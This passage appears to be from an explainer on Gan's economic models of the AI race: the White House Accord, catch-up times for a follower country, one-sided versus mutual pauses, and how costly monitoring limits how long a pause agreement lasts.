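Gan uses these results to judge the White House Accord. Its signatories agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but the accord sets no limit on speed. In the model, it might therefore reduce danger by improving safety work, but it wouldn't slow the race. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that an audit can't affect a developer's research share. In practice, an auditor might find a problem that delays a training run.

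### What a fixed research share leaves out

The developers in this model start even and never change pace, so the model, like the earlier ones with a single choice, can't show whether a leader would relax or a follower would give up. It also leaves out the kind of response found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where one developer's restraint can lead to the other's, so it may understate what one company could achieve by showing restraint first.

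A fixed share also rules out a slowdown limited to the period when it would help most. AI Futures Project argues that this period comes late in the process, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's companion paper on compute, the best rules that cut research do so mostly at the start, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later stage. They disagree partly because Gan assumes that a month of safety work produces as much knowledge with weak models as with strong ones.

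### How long a lead lasts once the leader stops

The common rule also doesn't account for foreign competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country that is six months behind and keeps racing. That country would overtake developers following the 0.06% rule after about 13.6 months, long before they finished.

AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The catch-up time can exceed the lead because a follower copies as well as doing its own research, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose the gap is *G*, the follower's own research closes *a* of it each month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of whatever remains. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after:

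*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

For a six-month lead to last twelve months, copying would have to close about 13% of the gap each month and supply 80% of the follower's initial progress. The follower would close the first half of the gap in under four months and the second half in more than eight. The share from copying would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Gan infers these shares from the one-year estimate, so they are not evidence of how much Chinese developers copy. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months.

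A one-sided pause can still help within those limits. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80%, when both countries race, to 29%. But this assumes that once one country finishes, neither country's programme is dangerous any longer. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

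Both countries could instead agree to pause. The gap between their models would stay the same, but their stocks of chips would keep growing, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could move. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

The agreement therefore needs better monitoring as time passes. Suppose each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the agreement, 1 in an open race, and 3.2 if it makes a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time. If the other side detects the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating then brings no gain if the chance of timely detection is at least 32%. At the start, monitoring good enough for this reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each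 gains from the agreement. The reduction grows over time, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, and by two years the reduction is 1.8.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, that would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. Gan had no evidence for the values that the two countries put on these outcomes, so the durations are only illustrative. The faster the countries' compute grows, the sooner the agreement fails. It would last only 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months instead of six, which suggests that limiting new chips as well as training would help a pause last.
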